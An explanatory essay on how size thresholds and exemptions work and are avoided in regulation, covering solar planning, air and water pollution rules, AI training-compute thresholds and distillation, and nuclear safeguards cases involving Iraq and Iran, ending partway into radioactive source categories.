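# Size thresholds and exemptions in the control of hazardous technology, from nuclear material to AI models

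## How a size threshold works and how rules with one are escaped

From 2008 until the end of 2025, a solar farm of more than 50 megawatts in England needed consent from a government minister, while smaller projects went to the local council. By December 2024, developers had built or planned 174 solar farms of 49.9 megawatts but proposed none between 50 and 99.9, according to Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024).

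The 50-megawatt line was a size threshold, a measured amount above which a rule, or a stricter part of it, applies. Thresholds are common in planning, tax and pollution law. Governments also use them to control technologies that can do far more damage than a solar farm, measuring kilograms of uranium, grams of a chemical and, more recently, the computation used to train an AI model. The amount is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that a rule uses in place of the hazard. Planners, for example, care about how much land a solar farm covers and how it affects its neighbours, and its capacity in megawatts is a rough guide to both.

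Lawmakers accept a rough guide because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. A company can work out whether the rule will apply before it builds anything. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas Notches*, a review of sudden jumps in tax schedules, adds that governments often seem to choose sharp lines because people notice and understand them more easily than a sliding scale. Thresholds also spare small businesses. A permit application or an annual audit costs much the same whatever the size of the business, so the burden is greatest, relative to size, for the smallest. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, gives this as the usual justification for exempting small firms, but warns that they may do a disproportionate share of the harm because they are exempt.

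Crossing a size threshold can trigger a report, closer scrutiny or a ban. American corporations with more than $10 million of assets must file a tax form, Schedule M-3, that reconciles the profit in their accounts with their taxable income. Crossing the English solar threshold led to a long public examination and a minister's decision. The airport rule on liquids bans containers of more than 100 millilitres. Putting a ban's threshold in the wrong place is worse than misplacing a reporting threshold, because it can stop a harmless activity altogether instead of just creating needless paperwork. People would probably work harder to avoid a ban, but some avoid reporting duties too. Kaplow cites research showing that American firms stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting.

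### Ways out of a rule

The simplest way to escape a rule with a size threshold is to stay just below the threshold, which is lawful and sometimes what the lawmaker hoped for. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that can emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant is a "major source" and needs costly permits. A plant capable of emitting 150 tons a year can instead accept binding limits, such as on its operating hours, that hold it to 95 tons and make it a "synthetic minor" source. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021), reported 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019, compared with 12,282 major sources. The limits make the air cleaner if plants keep to them. The auditors reviewed 16 permits for gas extraction sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, which contained 529 limits. For 102 of these, the paperwork had too little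 information to judge whether the limit was technically accurate, and 55 lacked enough monitoring to show whether the pollution controls achieved the assumed reduction. A plant with such a permit could exceed the major-source threshold undetected.

Splitting means dividing an activity into parts that each stay below a threshold. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the annual property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels per square metre, on the whole floor area, for larger flats. Going just past 120 square metres therefore added about 1,680 shekels to the annual bill. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjoining flats, each below the limit, and knocked down the wall between them. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds up separate amounts before comparing the total with the threshold. Airports had such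 a rule for liquids from the start, requiring all the small bottles to fit in a single one-litre bag.

An exemption frees something from a rule that would otherwise cover it, because of its size, form, user or purpose. Problems arise when the use goes beyond what the exemption was meant to allow, as when Iraq made undeclared use of a reactor fuel element that was exempt from international inspection. In a recent example from air pollution law, the AI company xAI ran gas turbines without an air permit to power its supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. Hardiman reported in *XAI removing some turbines in next two months* that the company relied on an exemption for temporary use that covers a machine's first 364 days.

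Reclassification means describing or redesigning an item so that it falls in a less regulated category. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. Indonesia's lighter tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers. Both examples come from Slemrod's review. A similar dispute arose when xAI parked 27 more turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where the state regulator held that they needed no permit. According to News From The States, the regulator relied on a federal exemption for portable "nonroad engines", and opponents say it misread that exemption. The federal position is unclear. In a January 2026 notice, quoted in a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, the Environmental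 Protection Agency said it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The law firm Clark Hill reads the same notice as leaving room to regulate them as nonroad engines.

When a rule applies only to items on a list, people can still escape it by switching to an unlisted substitute that does the same job. The substitute can be worse than the original. Kaplow cites simulations in which more lenient fuel-economy standards for large vehicles shifted sales towards those vehicles and increased carbon dioxide emissions.

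Any of these moves may be avoidance, which is lawfully arranging one's affairs to stay outside a rule, or evasion, which is escaping it by breach or deceit. A plant that accepts a 95-ton limit avoids the stricter regime if it keeps to the limit, but evades it if it emits 150 tons. It is not always clear at the time which has happened. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the Mississippi turbines in federal court in April 2026, and whether xAI avoided the permit rule or breached it depends on what "nonroad engine" means.

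### Drift

A rule can also weaken through drift, which is technical change that leaves a hazard outside the rule without anyone intending it. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and researchers then find a way to get the same ability from half as much. Models as capable as those the lawmaker had in mind would now fall below the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat such gains as gradual technical progress, distinct from active circumvention.

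Some proxies are more exposed to this than others. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compared computation with the size of a bank. Banks face heavier rules as they grow, but companies generally want to grow. Computation is a cost that developers would cut even without a law. A threshold gives them another reason to cut it, so drift and avoidance both reduce the computation used, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart.

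Technical change can also push harmless things over a threshold. Lord Hunt, the energy minister, told the House of Lords that solar panels had improved so much since 2008 that mid-sized sites now exceeded 50 megawatts, which put them in a planning regime meant for projects of national importance (Hansard, 2025). Developers responded by keeping their sites just under the limit to avoid that regime. Enforcement would not have helped because they were breaking no rule, so the government had to change the limit.

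### Notches and bunching

A firm can make more money by giving up business to stay under a threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any firm that handles 100 units or more of some material, compliance costs a flat $20,000 a year, and each unit brings in $1,000 of profit before that cost. A firm that handles 105 units makes $105,000 and keeps $85,000 after compliance costs. If it shrinks to 99 units, it loses $6,000 of profit but avoids the $20,000 cost, so it keeps $99,000.

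If the largest exempt size is *L*, the fixed cost of complying is *K* and the profit per unit is *m*, a firm that would otherwise choose size *x* earns more by shrinking to *L* whenever *m*(*x* − *L*) is less than *K*. In this example, that applies to every firm that would otherwise have between 100 and 118 units. At 119 units the two choices are equally profitable, and above that complying is more profitable.

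Larger firms can avoid the rule by splitting their holdings. An owner with 300 units in one place keeps $280,000 after paying for compliance. Three separate holdings of 99 units bring in $297,000, and the owner keeps $287,000 of that even if each of the two extra sites costs $5,000 a year to run. The rule applies to none of the three holdings, although together they contain 297 units, almost three times the threshold.

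Economists call a jump of this sort a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes it from a kink, where only the slope changes, as when a higher rate of income tax applies only to earnings above a threshold. A chart of firm sizes should show a cluster just below a notch, known as bunching, and a gap just above it. The solar figures show both. In practice the gap is rarely so clear, because people cannot always adjust. Slemrod describes a study of Pakistani income tax by Kleven and Waseem, who found marked bunching below the notches but also many wage earners stuck just above them, who would have kept more money if they had earned slightly less.

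Facilities can cluster just below a size threshold for reasons other than avoidance, since barns and machines come in standard sizes. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, tested for avoidance by comparing farm sizes before and after a rule change. American water pollution law set stricter rules for hog farms with more than 2,500 animals, and in 2003 the government tightened those rules without moving the threshold. In the 2002 agricultural census, the size distribution of farms that fatten pigs for market was smooth around 2,500 animals. By the 2007 census it had a sharp break there, although the industry as a whole was moving to larger farms. Sneeringer and Key estimated that about 8 per cent of the potentially regulated farms near the threshold had stayed below it to avoid the rules, and up to 23 per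 cent in some states. The share was higher among new farms, at 10.5 per cent according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), presumably because an owner who has yet to build can choose any size.

*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) matched Iowa's records of hog farms with data from pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 per cent downstream of the large farms, most of all in months of heavy rain, so the rules worked on the farms they covered. But pollution rose downstream of the exempt mid-sized farms, which had multiplied, and the net effect on water quality was indistinguishable from zero. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen attributed the growth in mid-sized farms to the cutoff, though it is harder to establish how much of that growth the rule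 caused than how the water changed.

### The two errors of a line

Any threshold covers some harmless things and misses some dangerous ones. In another invented case, 100 sites store a chemical, and ten of them are dangerous because they are badly run or close to houses. A threshold of 100 units covers 30 sites, including seven of the dangerous ones, so 23 harmless sites must comply and three dangerous sites escape the rule. A threshold of 50 units covers 60 sites and misses only one dangerous site, but 51 harmless sites must comply. A threshold of 200 units covers ten sites, six of them harmless, and misses six dangerous ones.

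Raising a size threshold exempts more dangerous cases, while lowering it covers more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the regulator needs a better proxy for risk, such as distance from the nearest house, but that is usually harder to measure. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that tests of what an AI model can do track risk more closely than the amount of computation does, but are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter.

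People also react when a threshold changes. England's solar threshold rose to 100 megawatts on 31 December 2025 (Mills & Reeve, *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, 2026). The government had first proposed 150 megawatts, and it planned to check whether projects cluster below the new limit.

A firm that shrinks to escape a rule may do less harm than one that stays above the threshold and complies. Kaplow's model accounts for this because it recognizes that regulated output usually does some harm too. Suppose each unregulated unit does $10 of damage. A firm that shrinks from 115 units to 99 then does $990 of damage. If it had stayed at 115, it would have done $1,035 under a rule that cut the damage per unit by a tenth, or $575 under a rule that halved it. Bunching below the threshold is therefore most worrying when the rule is effective. Kaplow also shows that high compliance costs, the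 usual argument for a generous exemption, do not necessarily justify one.

### Training compute, FLOP and distillation

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model does its task well. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

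The total number of operations is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which at its rated speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, one of the thresholds lawmakers have chosen, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year.

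Training compute has most of what lawmakers look for in a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and because it rises with spending on chips and electricity, a high threshold exempts small companies. It also tracks ability up to a point, since models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. It tracks ability least well after the main training run, when developers refine the model further. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that this fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, but could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model can therefore become much more hazardous with little increase in measured compute.

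Distillation also weakens the match. It means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model. The developer collects the strong model's answers to many questions and trains the smaller model, the "student", to produce answers similar to those of the "teacher". The student gains part of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. If the teacher took 10^26 operations and the student 10^24, a rule applied to each model separately counts the student as using a hundredth of the teacher's computation. Developers have ordinary reasons to distill, since small models are cheaper to run, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold would do the same. An aggregation rule could add the teacher's operations to the student's, but when the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know the figure.

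## Nuclear safeguards and small amounts of material, 1970 to 2003

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Each country signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful activities. The agreements follow the structure and content of a model text, INFCIRC/153, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains. Iraq's agreement, which took effect in February 1972, and Iran's, which took effect in May 1974, have the same article numbers and almost the same wording.

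Safeguards rely largely on bookkeeping. Under Iraq's agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iraq and the Agency* (1973), the government measures its nuclear material and reports every change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs. Inspectors check these records against the material itself. The government must also describe any new facility before nuclear material enters it. These measures are meant to reveal in good time whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity of material to weapons.

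Safeguards tighten as nuclear material gets closer to being usable. They do not apply to mining and ore processing. A country that imports partly processed uranium for nuclear use has to tell the IAEA how much there is and what it contains. Once uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, Article 34(c) brings it under all the other safeguards procedures.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium, the other usual bomb material, forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and chemists can separate it from the spent fuel.

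### The exemption and the effective kilogram

A government can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. Article 37, which corresponds to paragraph 37 of the model, limits the total exempt in a country at any one time to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium, and twenty tonnes of uranium depleted to 0.5 per cent or less. The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise these limits for all countries.

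Plutonium counts towards the one-kilogram limit at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so 2 kilograms at 50 per cent use up the whole allowance. For uranium between the natural level and 20 per cent, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. At 10 per cent, the multiplier is 5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05, so 20 kilograms use up the allowance. The two formulas give the same result at 20 per cent, so there is little to gain from keeping enrichment just below that level.

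The agreement does not explain why it exempts small amounts, but its other articles suggest the reasons. The IAEA must avoid hampering a country's economic development and may ask only for the information it needs. It must concentrate its checks on material that could readily be made into a weapon and do no more inspections than it needs to be effective. Checking a few grams of plutonium in a university laboratory would take up inspectors' time, even though that amount would not bring anyone much closer to a bomb.

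The exemption is harder to abuse than many size thresholds. A government has to ask for it, so the IAEA learns that the material exists. The limits apply to the national total, so a government gains nothing by splitting a stock among several laboratories. The controls are weaker once the exempt material has left the accounts. Article 38 provides for reapplying safeguards if someone plans to process or store the material with safeguarded material, but does not mention processing it alone. Some later agreements, such as the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), require information on where exempt material is and how it is used.

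Other thresholds in the agreement use a special unit, the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a decimal. The multiplier is 0.0001 for uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which includes natural uranium, and 0.00005 for thorium and for uranium at 0.5 per cent or below.

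| Material | Amount that fills the exemption | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 93% | 1.08 kg | 1.16 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 3% | 222 kg | 1,111 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA may make one routine inspection a year at a facility with up to five effective kilograms, and more at larger ones. A country must give advance notice of any import or export of more than one effective kilogram. Shipments to or from the same country over three months count together, so a buyer cannot avoid the notice requirement by splitting an order into several small consignments within that period.

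### Iraq's exempt fuel element

Iraq began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, soon after joining the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation. In 1979 the Italian firm SNIA-Techint sold Iraq a small laboratory for separating and handling plutonium. NTI notes that this laboratory stayed outside safeguards, while the reactors and fuel plant that Iraq bought from France and Italy in the same decade were placed under safeguards.

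From 1983 to 1987 the laboratory's staff practised on fuel that had never been in a reactor. In 1988 they processed a spent fuel element from the IRT-5000, a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and recovered 2.26 grams of plutonium and 920 grams of uranium (Albright, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, 1997). The element was exempt from safeguards. Processing it appears to have been lawful, because Albright, who took part in the inspections that followed, describes only the laboratory's later work as a violation.

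The element was also far below the exemption limit. An IAEA report published by the United Nations (1997) lists the reactor fuel Iraq had in November 1990. Only one type of element on the list was heavy enough to yield 920 grams of uranium. It contained about 1.27 kilograms of uranium enriched to 10 per cent. If the exempt element was of this type, it used less than 70 grams of the one-kilogram allowance. Iraq would have needed to process about 440 such elements to obtain a kilogram of plutonium.

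The laboratory then separated another 2.7 grams from natural uranium fuel that Iraq had made itself and irradiated in the same reactor. The quantity was almost the same as before, but this time Iraq had neither declared the material nor asked for an exemption, which breached its agreement. Iraq admitted the work in July 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Inspectors confirmed three rounds of processing and a total of about five grams, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A separate United Nations document puts the total at about six grams and records that inspectors filled the laboratory's glove boxes with cement.

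Five grams of plutonium was too little for a bomb, but separating it gave the staff practice. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a weapon. According to the United Nations report, the extraction team had gained experience from the laboratory work on plutonium and felt sure it could extract the uranium. The team designed, built and installed a plant in little more than three months, and planned to recover about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from fresh and lightly used fuel within another two or three months. Bombing in January 1991 wrecked the building before the team had dissolved any fuel. The IAEA estimated that the scheme could have brought Iraq's first bomb forward by two years.

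The report attributes the team's experience to the irradiated natural uranium, the unlawful part of the work, so how much the exempt fuel element contributed is less certain. But that element came first, and it was research-reactor fuel like the fuel the team later meant to dissolve. A limit in kilograms is a reasonable proxy for how close a country is to having enough material for a weapon, but a poor one for what chemists can learn, since they can practise most of the steps on a few grams.

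### The defence that the amount was insignificant

The IAEA's Board discussed the plutonium on 12 September 1991. The Australian governor, Wilson, said Iraq had argued in its defence that the amount was insignificant and the work experimental. The agency's Director General had already rejected this argument, and Wilson agreed with him, according to the summary record in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

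Germany's governor, Loosch, conceded that the IAEA might have been willing to exempt the three grams if Iraq had reported them, but said the excuse was invalid because Iraq had not. Article 37 is, if anything, more generous than Loosch suggested. Under it, the agency "shall" exempt material on request, provided the national total stays within the limits, and three grams is 0.3 per cent of the plutonium allowance. Iraq could probably have done the same chemistry lawfully, but it would have had to reveal that it was separating plutonium, which a government hiding a weapons programme had good reason to avoid.

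De la Fortelle, for France, argued that the size of the breach did not matter because safeguards depend on confidence that a state will keep its word. He also listed the inspectors' other findings. Iraq had irradiated about 11 kilograms of uranium in a safeguarded reactor to make the three grams of plutonium, irradiated another 8 kilograms without declaring it, and made a further 11 kilograms into fuel for later use. In July the Board had already condemned Iraq for hiding about 100 tonnes of natural uranium. These other activities made it hard to present the plutonium as an isolated experiment.

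Iraq's representative, Al-Kital, replied that his government had supplied everything the Board asked for and had set out its interpretation of the agreement in writing. Loosch quoted one of these documents, in which Iraq blamed the IAEA for not asking the reactor's staff to record the irradiation. He answered that a country intending to comply would have recorded it without being asked. The Board took note of Iraq's "further non-compliance" over Al-Kital's objection.

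Canada's governor, Lee, added that the concepts in the model agreement were not to blame, because Iraq had set out to evade them. That is fair for the 2.7 grams, which Iraq concealed despite a clear duty to report them, but less convincing for the exempt fuel element, which had been removed from the accounts with the IAEA's consent.

### Enrichment equipment on no control list

Iraq's main route to a bomb was enriched uranium. Supplier countries restricted sales of listed nuclear equipment, but their lists did not cover every method of enrichment, and Iraq took advantage of this gap. After Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, Iraqi scientists compared the available methods and recommended electromagnetic isotope separation. This process sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply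 than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used this method to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology.

Albright lists the advantages that the Iraqis saw in the method. The main equipment and the software were on no international export control list, which made them easy to buy. The method was also well documented, Iraq could build the prototypes itself, and one broken machine would not stop the others. The equipment was large and had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. According to the United Nations report, Iraq at first passed over centrifuges and lasers because they were technically harder and needed equipment under export control.

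Buyers could lawfully avoid the lists by choosing unlisted equipment, at least where the supplier's country had no other rule against the sale. But Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by using the equipment to enrich uranium that it had hidden from the IAEA. After the war it buried the machines and moved them between sites by convoy. According to FAS, inspectors who were held up at the front gate of one military camp photographed a convoy trying to leave by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

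The substitute worked badly. Iraq planned 90 separators at its first production site, Al Tarmiya, aiming to produce 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. By January 1991 it had installed eight, which had produced 685 grams of uranium enriched to an average of about 4 per cent. Research machines elsewhere had made about 640 grams at 7.2 per cent. Hardly any of this uranium was highly enriched. Export controls probably slowed Iraq by making the alternatives harder to pursue, although Iraq had other reasons for choosing this method and might have struggled with centrifuges too.

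The lists did not keep Iraq away from centrifuges for long. It turned to them in 1987, and German experts and businessmen soon helped extensively with designs and supplies. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had been confident that they could keep evading the controls on carbon fibre for the rotors. The laser programme fared worse, which the Iraqis blamed on export controls and the refusal of several suppliers to sell. Listing more equipment would also have made the electromagnetic route harder, but a list can only cover methods that its drafters think someone will use. This is one argument for catch-all controls on unlisted goods.

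### Iran's unreported uranium

In 1991, the year the Board dismissed Iraq's plea about three grams of plutonium, Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. The shipment consisted of 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which becomes the gas that centrifuges enrich, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) states that the supplier country confirmed the transfers only after repeated enquiries. Iran then acknowledged them in February 2003. It had kept the material at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran.

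In a letter that month, Iran said it had not reported the import because the total did not exceed one effective kilogram. The total was indeed below that threshold. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the weight of UF6, 76 per cent of UF4 and 88 per cent of UO2, so the shipment contained roughly 676, 303 and 353 kilograms of uranium in these forms, or about 1,330 kilograms altogether. Multiplying this by 0.0001, the factor for natural uranium, gives 0.13 effective kilograms, less than a seventh of the threshold.

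But Iran had applied the threshold to the wrong duty. Article 95 requires advance notice of imports above one effective kilogram, while other articles require a report after an import of any size. All three compounds were pure enough to fall under Article 34(c), so the full set of procedures applied, including monthly reports of every change in the stock. The IAEA therefore rejected Iran's reading and described advance notice as an additional requirement for larger shipments.

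Other articles in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974) support the IAEA's reading. Article 65 allows a government to combine small changes, such as transfers of samples for analysis, into a single entry, which would hardly be necessary if small changes went unreported. Article 49 requires information about places that regularly use nuclear material but are too small to count as facilities. Article 34(b) requires a country to report imports of less refined uranium in any quantity, unless they are for non-nuclear purposes. Iran's reading would therefore have had the odd result that Iran had to report a drum of uranium concentrate but not several tonnes of UF6, which is much closer to being usable in a weapon.

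Iran could have applied to exempt the uranium, since 1.3 tonnes is well within the ten-tonne limit, but the application would have disclosed it. Iran breached the agreement by not reporting the uranium, whether it misread the terms or used the threshold as an excuse.

As in Iraq, the material was more useful for experiments than for a bomb. The whole shipment contained about 9.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Albright assumed that an Iraqi weapon would use 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which contains about 14 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran had used some of the UO2 to test processes for a large uranium conversion plant and had irradiated small amounts in a research reactor without declaring it. In 2000 it had turned most of the UF4 into uranium metal, which neither its existing nor its planned reactors needed as fuel. It denied processing any of the UF6. Inspectors found one cylinder lighter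 than declared, and Iran blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms. The IAEA was still checking that account and asking how Iran had developed centrifuges without testing them on UF6.

Iran reported the uranium import on 15 April 2003, about twelve years late. In June it still had to send the IAEA reports on what it had done with the material.

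## Closing the small-quantity gaps in nuclear rules, 1991 to 2026

Until 1992, a country could lawfully build an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. Safeguards agreements leave the deadline for describing a new facility to separate practical arrangements with each government. The standard deadline was 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, so inspectors might have only six months to study a plant that had taken years to build. A government could also finish a plant in secret and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, before it had to report the plant.

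In February 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors set an earlier deadline for reporting the design of a new facility. A government now has to send a preliminary design as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises someone else to build one, and add detail as the design develops. It can no longer delay reporting by keeping the plant empty. But a government that wants to hide a plant can still dispute when it decided to build, because outsiders can see a building site or a delivery of uranium more easily than a decision.

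The Board could not impose the new deadline, because each government had to agree to change its own arrangements. Iran agreed only in February 2003, and in March 2007 it announced it was returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone. When Iran disclosed a half-built enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, it argued that under the old deadline it had reported the plant early.

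### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. A country with a protocol must describe activities that ordinary safeguards don't cover, and inspectors can visit more places there, usually with 24 hours' notice.

Under the protocol, the government must still tell the IAEA how much exempt material it has, where it is and what it is for, and inspectors can visit those places. With such a protocol in force, Iraq would have had to disclose what it was doing with its exempt fuel element or lie about it. But the government updates this information only once a year, by 15 May, for the previous calendar year, so it could process exempt material in January and wait 16 months to report it.

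The protocol also has aggregation rules for uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards. A country must now report imports for non-nuclear purposes, such as colouring glass, once they total more than ten tonnes of uranium in a year, even if each consignment is smaller. A country that buys six tonnes from one supplier and six from another has to report both purchases. The export rule is looser because it adds up only shipments to the same country.

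The government must report each place that holds more than ten tonnes of this uranium. It must also add up the amounts held at places with between one and ten tonnes, and report the total if it exceeds ten tonnes. Places with less than a tonne do not count, so 20 stores of 0.9 tonnes each, or 18 tonnes in total, would not have to be reported under this rule. The one-tonne minimum saves governments from tracing every drum. The risk is modest because this uranium still needs refining and enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

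Governments must also declare factories that make certain enrichment equipment, even if the factories contain no nuclear material. This equipment includes electromagnetic separators, which Iraq chose partly because no export list covered them.

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The protocol is voluntary, and a government that wants to hide nuclear activities has the least reason to accept it. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2006. It resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

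The extra information has helped the IAEA move away from planning inspections mainly around the amount of material at each site. For countries where it has a protocol and has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it estimates how long each possible route to a weapon would take. It gives more scrutiny to faster routes and to those involving more sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

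### Catch-all export controls

Foreign companies had also sold Iraq unlisted equipment, which better declarations would not have stopped. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, had concentrated on items made especially for nuclear use. In April 1992 its members agreed on a second list of about 65 dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, making purchases like Iraq's harder to repeat.

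A catch-all control applies to goods that are on no control list if the supplier knows, or its government warns it, that the buyer wants them for a weapons programme. A firm can sell an unlisted pump to a dairy without a licence, but not to a suspected centrifuge workshop. Several countries adopted or widened such controls in the early 1990s, as inspectors traced Iraq's purchases back to Western firms. The European Union included one in its first common export regulation, which took effect in 1995. An exporter needed a licence for unlisted dual-use goods once its government told it they might be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knew this had to tell the authorities, who decided whether to require a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all to its guidelines in 2004.

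Catch-all controls are harder for companies to follow than a list. An exporter can compare a product with a technical specification in an afternoon, but may know very little about a trading company that says it is buying for someone else. A firm that asks no questions can also more easily claim ignorance afterwards. The controls therefore depend heavily on governments identifying suspicious buyers and warning suppliers in time. Their effect is hard to measure because refused sales rarely become public.

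### The small quantities protocol

A much larger exemption remained throughout the 1990s. Since 1974 the IAEA had offered countries with little or no nuclear material a standard small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed procedures in the safeguards agreement. A country qualified if it stayed within the ordinary limits for exempt material and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. Many countries that joined the treaty had no nuclear industry, so full safeguards would have created paperwork for them even though inspectors would have had almost nothing to inspect.

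Unlike a government asking for an ordinary exemption, a government with the 1974 protocol did not have to tell the IAEA what it held, even in an initial report. It had to give notice before it exceeded the limits, and six months before it put nuclear material into a facility. Meanwhile, the protocol suspended the IAEA's right to inspect, so inspectors could not check whether a country had broken the rules by exceeding the limits without notice.

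A country could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium on these terms. An enrichment plant that left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste could turn that into about 44 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, almost enough for three bombs of the size Albright assumed for Iraq. The country would need such a plant and would have to declare it before the uranium went in, but it could lawfully stockpile the uranium without telling the IAEA.

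In June 2005 the IAEA's Board endorsed the view that small quantities protocols were a "weakness" of the safeguards system, according to the agency's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*. The Board approved a revised text that September. Countries that adopt it must report all their nuclear material at the start, provide early design information on any planned facility and accept inspections. They still avoid much of the routine bookkeeping. At the time, 76 states had a small quantities protocol in force and another 12 had signed one.

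Saudi Arabia signed its protocol in June 2005, the same month as the Board's finding and about three months before the revised text was available, so it got the 1974 version. It kept that version while it planned nuclear power stations and built a small research reactor in Riyadh. This was lawful because the reactor had no fuel. When Saudi Arabia rescinded the protocol in 2024, the suspended parts of its safeguards agreement took effect.

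Other countries were also slow to change, because the Board could not rewrite protocols already in force and the IAEA had to exchange letters with each government. In the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia switched to the revised text. That left 86 states using the revised text and 13 using the 1974 version. The IAEA no longer draws an annual safeguards conclusion for those 13, because it has neither the reports nor the access to support one. Most of them probably have very little nuclear material, but the IAEA cannot confirm that.

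### Several small purchases of radioactive material

Countries face a similar problem in controlling radioactive sources within their own borders. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer, and engineers use them to check welds for flaws. The sources cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but someone could use them in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

The IAEA ranks radioactive sources in five categories by the harm they could do to a person who handled them. A category 3 quantity is between one and ten times the amount that could cause permanent injury. Category 2 runs from ten to 1,000 times that amount, and category 1 is anything larger. Two sources near the top of category 3 therefore add up to a category 2 quantity.

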